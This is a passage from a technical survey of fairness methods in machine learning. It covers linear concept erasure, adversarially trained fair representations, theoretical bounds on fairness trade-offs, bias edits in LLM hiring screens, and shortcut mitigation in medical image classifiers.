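The choice between LEACE and SPLICE also matters if nobody refits the last layer. Suppose the layer's existing weights are (0.6, 0.8). The covariance between the score and the label is 1 before erasure, 0.64 after LEACE and 1 after SPLICE. The theorem also does not apply if nonlinear layers follow the erasure, because those layers can respond differently to the two erased representations.

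Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters found that, on Bias in Bios, SPLICE removed gender with less damage to occupation prediction than earlier projections. But across all 28 occupations, the gap between men's and women's true positive rates fell only from about 14 to about 13 percentage points, which suggests that the gender direction was not the main cause of the gap.

The results for Llama language models are more encouraging, and here the output layer stays as it was, so SPLICE can have an advantage. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters used sentences about people in various occupations and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Some occupations suggest a gender only by stereotype, while words such as "waitress" state it. They fitted the equation

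$$\log \frac{\Pr(\text{he})}{\Pr(\text{she})} = \beta_0 + \beta_s s + \beta_f f$$

where $s$ is the stereotypical gender of the word and $f$ its factual gender. An ideal edit would bring the stereotype coefficient $\beta_s$ to zero and preserve the factual coefficient $\beta_f$. SPLICE reduced $\beta_s$ and kept $\beta_f$ higher than LEACE did. In this task, the two kinds of gender information are separate enough for an edit to treat them differently.

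### When the group predicts the label

Abhinav Kumar and colleagues argued in 2022 that a probe trained to detect an attribute also picks up task features correlated with it, so removing the probe's direction harms performance on the task. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2024), Holstege, Wouters and colleagues likewise found that existing methods tended to remove desirable features along with unwanted ones.

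He and colleagues use an identity that shows where the problem comes from. Let $q$ be the share of examples with $Y = 1$, $\rho_y$ the share of class $y$ that belongs to group 1, and $\mu_y$ the average representation of class $y$. Then

$$c_A = (1-q)\,c_{A|0} + q\,c_{A|1} + q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

where $c_{A|0}$ and $c_{A|1}$ are the covariances with the attribute within each class. The first two terms are what the representation reveals about the group among people with the same label. The last term appears only because the label is more common in one group, and it points along the task direction.

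If a network encoded a disease and nothing else, the first two terms would be zero. A group with more disease would still have a different average representation, so LEACE would remove exactly the direction that separates sick from healthy patients. No linear classifier could then detect the disease better than chance. SPLICE would not help, because $c_A$ and $c_Y$ would be parallel.

Estimating the direction on data in which group and label are independent makes the last term zero. He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE, a variant that removes only $c_{A|0}$ and $c_{A|1}$. It equalises the groups' average representations within each class, which is the linear counterpart of equalised odds. Ordinary LEACE equalises them over all classes combined, which is closer to demographic parity.

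If group and label are associated, a linear score that distinguishes the classes cannot have both the same overall average in each group and the same average across groups among patients with the same diagnosis. Suppose sick patients score $d$ higher on average than healthy patients in each group, and let $\beta$ be the disease rate in group 1 minus the rate in group 0. For the overall averages to match, patients in group 1 must score $\beta d$ lower on average than patients in group 0 with the same diagnosis. Erasure therefore leaves a gap between patients with the same diagnosis, even if there was none before.

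He and colleagues measured this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, and the attribute was the presence of a chest drain, the shortcut described in an earlier section. About 88% of images with a drain showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one, so $\beta$ is about 0.77. The table gives AUCs on held-out patients for representations from RAD-DINO, a network trained on X-rays.

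| What the classifier distinguishes | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax or not, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax or not, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Pneumothorax with a drain from images with neither, linear | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Pneumothorax without a drain from images with neither, linear | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
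| Drain or not among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, the linear classifier became much worse at recognising treated patients, as expected from the $\beta d$ shift. It also became worse at the clinically important task of recognising untreated patients, where the shortcut can't help because no images, with or without the disease, contain a drain. Erasing the shortcut direction removed some of the better signs of the disease rather than pushing the classifier towards them. The drain remained fairly easy to detect among patients with the same diagnosis.

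The task-conditional version avoided most of the damage but did not hide the drain any better. It also depends on rare cases, since only about 100 training images per fold showed a drain without pneumothorax. The results cover one attribute at one hospital. Because the "groups" are treated and untreated patients, the results measure damage to the task, not a gap between demographic groups.

On 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, most of them weakly associated, the loss from LEACE was much smaller. The forced shift caused part of this loss, lowering the AUC of linear classifiers by an average of 0.011 to 0.014 over all pairs and 0.031 to 0.039 in the most strongly associated third. The task-conditional version helped mainly in that third, and its average advantage over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

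Knowing each person's group does not solve the problem. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derive an "oracle" formula for this case, which subtracts the average difference between the groups directly:

$$z' = z - \frac{c_A}{\mathrm{Var}(A)}\,(A - \mathbb{E}[A])$$

Subtracting the average difference between groups changes the representation even less than ordinary LEACE does. But when disease is more common in one group, that difference includes the effect of the disease, so the subtraction overcorrects among patients with the same diagnosis. He et al. tested an existing method for medical images that makes the same correction. The method made the drain easier for a nonlinear classifier to detect within each diagnosis, raising the AUC by 0.066 to 0.142 across three networks.

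### Leftover clusters and nonlinear classifiers

An older objection comes from research on word embeddings. In 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg examined embeddings that had been debiased with methods such as the gender projection of Bolukbasi and colleagues, and found that words with male and female associations still formed separate clusters. The words kept their old neighbours, so a classifier could still recover their gender associations.

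That projection used a direction based on pairs such as "he" and "she", so it did not guarantee that words like "nurse" and words like "captain" would have the same average. Fitting LEACE on those words would guarantee this. Clusters can still remain, because groups with the same average can differ in spread or shape.

After the erasure, a newly trained linear layer gives both groups the same average score, even if a nonlinear classifier could still recover the group attribute from the representation. But if more network layers follow the erasure, they may reconstruct the attribute.

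In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured how well nonlinear classifiers could still predict a concept after linear erasure. They erased three concepts from the middle layers of 13 language models: gender in Bias in Bios, safety, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. After LEACE, a small neural network still predicted the concept 18 to 19 percentage points better than always guessing the more common value, averaged over the 39 combinations of model and concept. This average understates the problem for some concepts because it includes sycophancy, which linear methods had already removed.

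Their own method trains a nonlinear probe and moves each representation in the direction that most weakens the probe's prediction. To avoid damaging other information, it moves representations only along directions in which similar, unedited representations vary. After several steps, it trains a new probe and continues. The strongest version first applies LEACE and a correction for differences in spread. It reduced gender prediction to chance in 3 of 13 models when occupation accuracy could fall by at most one point, and in 12 of 13 when it could fall by up to five.

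Some information that linear erasure leaves behind can be removed with a moderate loss of performance. But Avitan and colleagues chose the best stopping point from the test results, which makes iterative methods look somewhat better than they would in use. They also inferred erasure from the failure of one type of probe, so a stronger probe might still recover the information, and they did not measure error rates by gender.

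*Density matching* aims to make the entire distributions of the two groups alike. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for a projection onto $k$ dimensions that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(r, r')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(s, s')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(r, s)]$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are the projected representations of two random members of one group, and $s$ and $s'$ are those of two random members of the other. The function $\kappa(r, s) = e^{-\|r-s\|^2/2\sigma^2}$ measures the similarity of two representations, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls with distance. The MMD is zero if members of different groups are as similar, on average, as members of the same group. With this $\kappa$, that happens only if the two groups' projected representations have identical distributions.

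The most effective version applies a form of LEACE first. It addresses the clustering objection fairly well for a set of word embeddings, where a nonlinear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male from female words fell from 100% to 51.8%. The downside was much greater on Bias in Bios. The gap in the table is the root mean square, across occupations, of the difference between women's and men's true positive rates for a nonlinear classifier trained after erasure.

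| Dimensions kept | Occupation accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (original) | 79.5 | 15.6 |
| 350 | 72.7 | 10.4 |
| 250 | 70.1 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 54.1 | 8.2 |

After more than 700 dimensions were removed, leaving 50, a probe predicted gender with 54.1% accuracy, close to the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. But occupation accuracy fell by 25 points, about a third of the original classifier's correct answers. With 350 dimensions left, the gap shrank by a third and accuracy fell by seven points. Because the classifier got fewer occupations right overall, part of the improvement may be levelling down. The results do not include the separate rates for men and women that would settle this.

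Density matching reduced accuracy less on a set of tweets with equal numbers of happy and sad messages in African-American and Standard American English. With 50 dimensions left, the gap between the two varieties of English fell from 15.0 to 6.9 points and accuracy fell from 75.8% to 71.8%. The datasets differ in many ways, but this result fits the explanation above that erasure does the most damage when the attribute and the label are correlated. Occupation is correlated with gender, but the tweets were balanced so that sentiment was not correlated with the variety of English.

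### Language models that screen job applicants

Recent hiring studies have tested edits inside much larger models. Audits show that these models treat otherwise identical applicants differently, although which group they favour varies. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026), Wang, Shen and Thaler gave 29 models candidate profiles for 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than identical white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that a model from 2023 favoured white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points, while newer ones favoured Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

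Removing names from a job application does not remove all information about the applicant's group. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) added languages, hobbies and activities typical of different groups in Singapore to 100 neutral, anonymous résumés. Models could infer ethnicity from the languages alone, and they favoured markers associated with Chinese and white men. *Beyond the Name* (2026) kept the languages identical across 620 résumés, and models still recovered demographic attributes from the prose at an overall rate of 0.757. Editing a model's representations could in principle remove such clues wherever they occur in the text.

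In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested such an edit on four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate was enough to keep racial gaps in interview rates below two percentage points. When the prompts also described a real company or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared across the open and commercial models tested, consistently favouring Black and female candidates.

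To find the race and gender directions, Karvonen and Marks took the difference between the models' average internal activity for the two groups in a separate set of artificial scenarios, and divided it by each coordinate's standard deviation. They then changed the activity $v$ at every layer and every word:

$$v' = v - \sum_{d} (u_d^\top v - b_d)\,u_d$$

In this formula, $u_d$ is the direction for race or gender, scaled to length one, and $b_d$ is the midpoint between the two group averages along it. The edit therefore moves every applicant to the same neutral position along that direction. Setting the position to zero instead made the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

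The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually to below one. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership in a university's alumni network, even though the directions came from other text with explicit signals. On MMLU, a general test of knowledge, accuracy fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma 3 models. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edit did not work by rejecting or accepting everyone.

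This is much stronger evidence for changing representations than the one-point improvement on Bias in Bios, but the two experiments measure different things. Karvonen and Marks compared copies of the same résumé that differed in signs of race or gender, so the qualifications were identical. They did not know which applicants would have done well in the job, so the result cannot show that the model made equally many mistakes about each group. In Bias in Bios, men and women also write about different things and work in different occupations, and a gap can come from any of these differences.

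Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan had earlier erased a race subspace in two smaller models. According to Karvonen and Marks, this reduced bias by about half but worked poorly on prompts with different wording. Differences in how a model represents groups don't always affect its decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a direction for expertise and showed that shifting the models' representations along it changed how many applicants they hired. Applicants from different groups had different positions along this direction, but hiring rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

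## Training representations to be independent of group

Linear erasure edits a finished representation and guarantees only that a newly trained linear classifier cannot recover the group. Another family of methods trains the encoder so that no classifier, linear or not, can recover it. This aim goes back to Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, who wanted a representation that removes information identifying the group and keeps as much other information as possible. They imagined an impartial party, such as a regulator, computing the representations and companies training their own classifiers on them. If the representations contain no information about the group, no company's classifier can favour one group, accidentally or deliberately.

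Their method places a number of prototypes among the training examples and describes each person by $K$ probabilities, one per prototype, which are higher for nearer prototypes. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms. One is the error in predicting the label, and another is the error in reconstructing the person's data from the prototypes. The third is the fairness term

$$L_z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left| M_k^{+} - M_k^{-} \right|$$

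where $M_k^{+}$ and $M_k^{-}$ are the two groups' average probabilities for prototype $k$. The prediction is a weighted average of one value per prototype. If two prototypes have the values 0.9 and 0.2, and both groups have average probabilities of 40% and 60% for them, the average prediction is 0.48 in both groups.

Linear erasure imposes the same condition, that the averages be equal in both groups. A nonlinear classifier could still recover the group from the $K$ probabilities if they are more spread out in one group than in the other.

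### An encoder against an adversary

Edwards and Storkey replaced the fairness term with a second network in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015). This network, the adversary, learns to predict the group from the representation, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. In the notation of the earlier sections, the usual objective is

$$\min_{f,\,g}\;\max_{h}\;\; L_Y\big(g(f(x)),\,y\big) \;-\; \lambda\, L_A\big(h(f(x)),\,a\big)$$

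Here $f$ is the encoder, $g$ the classifier and $h$ the adversary. $L_Y$ is the loss for predicting the label, $L_A$ is the adversary's loss for predicting the group, and $\lambda$ sets how much the adversary matters. Training alternates between two steps:

1. With the encoder and classifier fixed, the adversary's weights change so that it predicts the group better.
2. With the adversary fixed, the encoder's and classifier's weights change so that the label loss falls and the adversary's loss rises.

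Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) proved in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* that hiding group membership from an adversary limits unfairness. Suppose a classifier predicts positive for 50% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. An adversary can copy that classifier and guess "group 0" when the prediction is positive and "group 1" otherwise. It then correctly identifies 50% of group 0 and 70% of group 1. These shares add up to 120%, compared with 100% for guessing without information. The 20-point advantage equals the classifier's demographic parity gap. So if the best possible adversary has no advantage, every classifier built on the representation satisfies demographic parity.

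The proof requires the best possible adversary, but training uses one network that is still learning. Edwards and Storkey give no guarantee that the procedure converges. They report that the encoder gets weak gradients if the adversary is too good and uninformative ones if it is too poor. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg found that group information can remain in text representations even when the adversary fails during training. In one case the adversary ended at 49.0% accuracy, about chance, but a new network of the same design reached 56.0% when trained on the finished representations.

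Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, argue that many networks cannot remove information about the group. According to their theorem, if a network involves no randomness and its units never give the same output for two different inputs, as with the sigmoid function, every layer contains exactly as much information about the group as the input does. The proof also assumes that the weight matrices do not merge different inputs, but a projection does. The theorem also doesn't cover networks with ReLU units, rounding or random noise. Because information can be present but too hard for a classifier to extract, Cerrato and colleagues also ran automated searches for classifiers that could recover the group, fitting about 110,000 models across eight methods and six datasets. They conclude that methods without randomness or rounding have serious problems removing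 information about the group, even when their representations look fair at first.

### Independence within each class

Training an encoder against an adversary that predicts group from the representations of all patients, sick and healthy together, can suppress core features. Suppose 40% of one group and 10% of another have a disease, and a mark on the scan appears in 80% of sick and 20% of healthy patients in both groups. The mark then appears in 44% of the first group and 26% of the second, so it helps the adversary predict the group. The encoder therefore has to weaken the mark's signal in the representation, although the mark is equally good evidence of disease in both groups.

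*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by training one adversary on the sick patients and another on the healthy ones. Among the sick, the mark appears in 80% of each group, so it doesn't help an adversary predict the group and the encoder can keep it. If both adversaries can do no better than chance, the groups have the same distribution of representations within each class, and every classifier built on those representations satisfies equalised odds. This is the nonlinear counterpart of task-conditional LEACE from the previous section. Madras and colleagues get the same guarantee by giving a single adversary the label as an extra input. Training the adversary on only one of the two classes gives equal opportunity.

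Other methods penalise the distance between the groups' distributions instead of using an adversary. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015) and *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (2018) use the maximum mean discrepancy, the measure behind density matching in the previous section, as a training penalty. *FairReL* (2026), a method for detecting deepfakes, compares only the groups' averages, but does so within each class.

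| Method | What it makes equal across groups | Fairness measure |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | Average probability of each prototype | Demographic parity |
| One adversary, without the label | Distribution of representations | Demographic parity |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Distribution of representations | Demographic parity |
| Adversary for each class, or one that receives the label | Distribution within each class | Equalised odds |
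| Adversary for one class only | Distribution within that class | Equal opportunity |
| Matching averages within each class | Average representation within each class | Equalised odds, approximately |

Training for one fairness criterion can leave a large gap on another. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) compares versions of the method by Madras and colleagues, measuring the equalised odds gap as the sum of the differences in false positive and false negative rates. The version trained for demographic parity had a demographic parity gap of 0.029 and an equalised odds gap of 0.244, while the version trained for equalised odds had gaps of 0.125 and 0.074 respectively. The standard adversary targets demographic parity, so it has the wrong objective for a developer who wants equal error rates.

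### The base-rate bound

Demographic parity also forces errors when positive labels are more common in one group. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that the two groups' error rates then add up to at least the difference between their base rates (the share of positive labels in each group).

The proof is short. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the base rates and $q$ the share of positive predictions, which demographic parity makes the same in both groups. If 40% of a group are sick and the model diagnoses only 25%, it must miss at least 15% of the group. In general, a group's error rate is at least $|p_a - q|$, so

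$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \;\ge\; |p_0 - q| + |q - p_1| \;\ge\; |p_0 - p_1|$$

With base rates of 40% and 10%, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points whatever features or classifier are used, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. The table shows the smallest possible errors for different values of $q$.

| Diagnosed in each group (%) | Error where 40% are sick (%) | Error where 10% are sick (%) | Sum |
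|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 25 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 40 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Diagnosing 25% of each group makes the overall error rates equal, but the errors are of different kinds. In the first group, the model misses 15 of every 40 sick patients, or 37.5%, and raises no false alarms. In the second, it misses no sick patients but falsely diagnoses 15 of every 90 healthy ones, or 17%. The model satisfies demographic parity but badly violates equalised odds.

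Average accuracy can be high even when a model does badly on a small group. If the first group is a tenth of the population and the model diagnoses 10% of each group, the overall error rate can be as low as 3%. All of these errors are missed diagnoses in the smaller group, where the model fails to diagnose three quarters of sick people.

If demographic parity holds only approximately, the bound falls by the size of the remaining gap. Zhao and Gordon tested this on the Adult dataset, where 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earn above the threshold. They raised the adversary's weight in steps and reported the sum and difference of the two groups' error rates, from which the separate rates can be calculated.

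| Adversary's weight | Men's error (%) | Women's error (%) | Difference (points) | Demographic parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 19.5 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 19.6 | 9.0 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 23.6 | 12.4 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

The adversary almost eliminated the demographic parity gap, which it was trained to reduce. But the difference in error rates between the groups barely changed, and both groups ended up with more errors. The bound explains only part of this increase. At a weight of 5, it requires the two groups' error rates to add up to at least about 16.5 points, but they added up to 29.5.

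Zhao and Gordon also prove a more favourable theorem, which gives an upper bound on the difference between the groups' error rates. The bound is the sum of three quantities: the noise in the labels, the distance between the groups' distributions, and the disagreement between the best decision rules for the two groups. Independence makes the second quantity zero. But if the base rates differ, the other two cannot both be zero, because two groups with the same distribution and the same noise-free rule would have the same base rate. So the theorem guarantees equal accuracy only when the base rates are equal.

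The bound does not apply to class-conditional training, which allows a perfect classifier, but overall error rates can still differ between groups. Suppose a model misses 20% of the sick and gives false alarms to 10% of the healthy in both groups. With the same base rates as before, 40% and 10%, its overall error rates are 14% and 11%. On the Adult dataset, Zhao and colleagues nearly eliminated the difference in error rates between men and women by also weighting both classes equally in the label loss. However, the sum of the two groups' error rates rose considerably, and since women started with the lower rate, theirs must have gone up.

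### An impossibility proof, premise by premise

The base-rate bound concerns only one kind of bias. Jones and colleagues aimed for a result that covers every kind. They divide the input, as before, into features of the condition, $X_Z$, and features of the group, $X_A$, and call the data unbiased if $X_A$ adds nothing to the prediction once $X_Z$ is known. Their argument uses mutual information, $I(\cdot\,;\cdot)$, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let $R_{\text{std}}$ be the representation from standard training and $R_{\text{ind}}$ the group-independent one.

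1. A group-independent representation can depend only on $X_Z$, since $X_A$ by definition reveals the group.
2. Standard training encodes the features needed to predict the label and ignores the rest. It therefore encodes group features only if the training data are biased.
3. Removing group information is *effective* if standard training would have encoded some of it, so that $I_{\text{train}}(A; R_{\text{std}}) > I_{\text{train}}(A; R_{\text{ind}}) = 0$. This requires biased training data.
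4. The removal is *harmless* if the representation reveals as much about the label in the test data as the whole input does, so that $I_{\text{test}}(Y; R_{\text{ind}}) = I_{\text{test}}(Y; X_Z, X_A)$. A representation that depends only on $X_Z$ can achieve this only if $X_A$ adds nothing, so the test data must be unbiased.
5. If training and test data come from the same distribution, they cannot be biased and unbiased at once. The removal is then either ineffective or harmful.

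In the skin lesion example, ignoring skin colour therefore pays off only if its association with the label disappears in use.

The first premise is not true in general. Suppose a disease raises the brightness of a scan by one unit, and so does belonging to group 1. A brightness of one unit could then come from either. A network can identify the group from $X_A$, subtract one unit for members of group 1 and obtain a representation that equals the disease. If the disease is equally common in both groups, this representation is independent of the group and loses no information about the disease, although the network used $X_A$ to compute it. If standard training would have kept the group information as well, removing it is both effective and harmless, even though the data are biased. The proof therefore needs a further condition that excludes such corrections.

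The second premise is an idealisation, and the evidence on it is mixed. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) found some evidence for it in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*. They fitted new last layers to disease classifiers to predict the group from the classifiers' representations. When they had mislabeled some of one group's sick patients as healthy, the classifiers encoded more group information the more separable the groups were. With the original labels, they found no significant association between separability and encoded group information, and concluded that these classifiers did not appear to exploit the group. But with eleven data points, the analysis could easily have missed an association, and the lack of one does not mean that the representations contain no group information.

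*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) challenges the premise that training can make representations independent of group. It argues that developers cannot prevent models from learning to recognise sensitive attributes, even by applying removal methods at different layers. The race probes described earlier are also hard to reconcile with this premise, because Glocker and colleagues could predict race from a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about which features were relevant.

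If a network encodes group features without using them, removing them would count as effective and harmless but would not change any prediction. The more important exception is a network that uses irrelevant group features because it had too little data to learn that they are irrelevant. Jones and colleagues accept that enforcing independence might help such a network by restricting what it can learn. They doubt that this matters for large networks trained to convergence on large datasets, but medical datasets are often small.

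A weaker conclusion holds without either premise. An encoder cannot add information, so a representation contains no more information about the label than the input does. On data like the training data, a model whose representation is independent of group therefore cannot predict the label better than an ideal model that uses the whole input. Experiments are needed to find out whether independence can improve real models.

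### The 660-run study

Jones and colleagues trained networks on eleven pairs of a medical image dataset and a group attribute. Six pairs used chest X-rays from CheXpert and MIMIC, four used photographs of skin lesions and retinas with age or sex as the attribute, and one used skin images with skin type as the attribute. For each pair, they used standard training, an adversary applied to all patients together, and the class-conditional version. They ran each method on four versions of the data with five random seeds, for a total of 660 runs.

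They treated the original data as unbiased. For the other versions, they changed half of the sick patients in one group:

- They blurred the images, so that the condition looked different in that group.
- They removed the patients, so that the condition seemed rarer.
- They relabelled the patients as healthy, so that the labels followed a different standard.

They always tested on unaltered data and compared accuracy in each group with standard training.

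Without a distribution shift, the adversary did not help in any of the eleven pairs. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell in both groups, as the theory predicts. It fell most where the group was hard to recognise. Jones and colleagues suggest that the signs of group and disease are more entangled in such images, so removing one damages the other.

When the training and test data differed, the adversary's effect depended on the type of bias. When the networks had trained on blurred images, it raised accuracy for the affected group in the datasets with high group separability. It helped little when the bias came from missing patients or wrong labels. Blur is an extra visual cue that a network can ignore and that the sharp test images don't contain. Removing patients or changing labels instead changes how strongly the existing features predict the label, and hiding the group does not correct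 this.

Jones and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure the association between separability and the change in accuracy across the three biases combined. $\tau$ is the share of pairs of results that are in the same order on both measures minus the share in the opposite order.

| Adversary | $\tau$, unaffected group | $\tau$, affected group |
|---|---|---|
| Sees all patients together | 0.600 (p = 0.010) | 0.564 (p = 0.017) |
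| Class-conditional | 0.673 (p = 0.003) | 0.600 (p = 0.010) |

Eleven results form 55 pairs, so a $\tau$ of 0.600 means that 44 pairs were in the same order on both measures and 11 were in the opposite order. Much of the association comes from large losses at low separability that shrink towards zero as separability rises, so a high value does not mean that the adversary usually helped.

Separability may not be the cause, either. The AUC for predicting the group was at least 0.92 for all six chest X-ray pairs and below 0.90 for the other five pairs, but the X-ray datasets also differ from the others in size and in the diseases they cover. Jones and colleagues gave each adversary the same weight on every dataset, choosing weights that kept the adversary from predicting the group better than the base rate. A lower weight might have done less damage on the small datasets, but it would also have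 removed less group information.

### Making the geometry independent

Two proposals from 2026 change the target. Rathore (2026), in *Causal Manifold Fairness*, argues that matching distributions is not enough, because group membership can stretch or twist the data. The method trains an encoder $E$ together with a decoder $D$, which reconstructs the input from the representation. The matrix

$$G(z) = J_D(z)^\top J_D(z)$$

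describes how far the reconstruction moves when the representation changes slightly, where $J_D$ contains the decoder's first derivatives. Training penalises differences in $G$, and in the second derivatives, between each person and their counterfactual, meaning the same person with the other group attribute. A separate penalty pulls the two representations together.

Rathore tested this on one artificial dataset, a spiral that is wound differently in the two groups. The difference in $G$ fell from 16.387 with an ordinary autoencoder to 0.018, and the difference in curvature fell from 4.317 to 0.046. The error in reconstructing the input rose from 0.070 to 0.754. The method therefore achieves the intended invariance in this example, but there is no evidence that it reduces a fairness gap. Label accuracy was 99.5% with the new method and already 100% with the ordinary autoencoder, so there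 was no gap to close.

The experiment also does not show that the geometric penalty is needed. The decoder receives only the representation, so if a person and their counterfactual have the same representation, $G$ is the same for both. The simpler penalty could therefore have produced the whole result. Testing the simpler penalty alone would settle this, but Rathore compares the method only with the ordinary autoencoder. The method also needs counterfactuals for training, which nobody observes outside artificial data.

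### Calibrating the groups instead of hiding them

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) question whether representations should be made independent of group. Removing everything correlated with a shortcut can also remove signs of the disease, and it requires retraining the encoder, which is impossible when a hospital uses a fixed, pretrained one. They trace the problem to the model's scores instead. Standard training tends to produce scores that are calibrated in each group, meaning that about 70% of the patients in a group who score 0.7 are sick. If patients with a chest drain are mostly sick in the training data, they therefore score higher than other patients whose lungs look the same.

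Their remedy is to adjust each group's scores as if the disease were equally common in both. Let $\pi_g$ be the prevalence in group $g$ and $\pi^*$ the common reference value. In terms of odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease, a score $r$ becomes a new score $r'$ with

$$\text{odds}(r') = \text{odds}(r) \cdot \frac{\text{odds}(\pi^*)}{\text{odds}(\pi_g)}$$

Suppose 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of those without one are sick, and the reference value is 50%. A score of 0.75 for a patient with a drain and a score of 0.25 for one without both become 0.5, because neither image contained any evidence apart from whether a drain was present.

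Kina and Petersen tested a version of this on CheXpert. They selected training images so that 75% of patients with pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of those without it did not. A standard network had an AUC of 0.995 when distinguishing sick patients with drains from healthy patients without them. Its AUC was 0.226, far below chance, for sick patients without drains and healthy patients with them. After recalibration, both AUCs were 0.73.

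If the adjustment curve is increasing, it keeps the patients within each group in the same order, so the improvement comes entirely from how the two groups' scores compare. The network had therefore learned real signs of the disease, but the drain's influence on the score had outweighed them.

This result is useful, but it does not show that independence fails, because a class-conditional adversarial method also repaired most of the damage, with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.68 in the same test. The test set had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of disease and drain, so an AUC of 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.07. With the pretrained network MedImageInsight, recalibration changed the two AUCs from 0.90 and 0.64 to 0.73 and 0.89. The harder cases became the easier ones, which suggests an overcorrection.

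Recalibration also worsens predictions on data like the training data, where the drain is a helpful clue. The hospital also has to know which patients have a drain when it uses the model. For a demographic attribute, it would need to know each patient's race or sex and apply a different curve to each group. If the disease is more common in one group, as heart disease is in older people, adjusting all groups to the same prevalence discards a legitimate risk factor. Kina and Petersen tested only chest drains, so the effect on gaps between demographic groups is unknown.

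## Deleting the simplest input features before training

The methods in the last two sections change a network's representation during or after training. Changing the data before training the main network takes less compute. If training favours simple features, we should be able to find those features with a model too weak to learn any others. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) applied this idea to small photographs with artificial shortcuts. It first trained a small network on the task, then trained the main network with less weight on the examples that the small one classified confidently, because those probably contained a shortcut.

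### Finding the examples where a shortcut fails

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, look at the weak model's mistakes instead. Their method, JTT, has two stages. They train a network in the standard way, stop early, and collect the training examples it misclassifies in an error set $E$. Then they train a second network that counts each of those examples $\lambda$ times:

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta; x, y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

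The method assumes that the first network learns the shortcut before the core feature, so that its mistakes are mostly examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These images made up 19.1% of the error set but 1.2% of the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group, standard (%) | Worst group, JTT (%) | Average, standard (%) | Average, JTT (%) |
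|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 95.6 | 88.0 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 92.6 | 91.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 82.4 | 78.6 |

JTT needs no group labels for training, but it needs them to choose when to stop the first network and how large to make $\lambda$. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. Some of JTT's benefit has little to do with shortcuts. The error set contained many waterbirds on water, probably because waterbirds are the rarer class, and removing them from the set lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points.

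Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proved a version of the assumption about the order of learning. In their model, each input is the sum of a core feature $v_c$, a shortcut $v_s$ and noise. A wide network with one hidden layer behaves almost like a linear model at first. After $t$ steps, the contributions of the two features to its score are roughly proportional to

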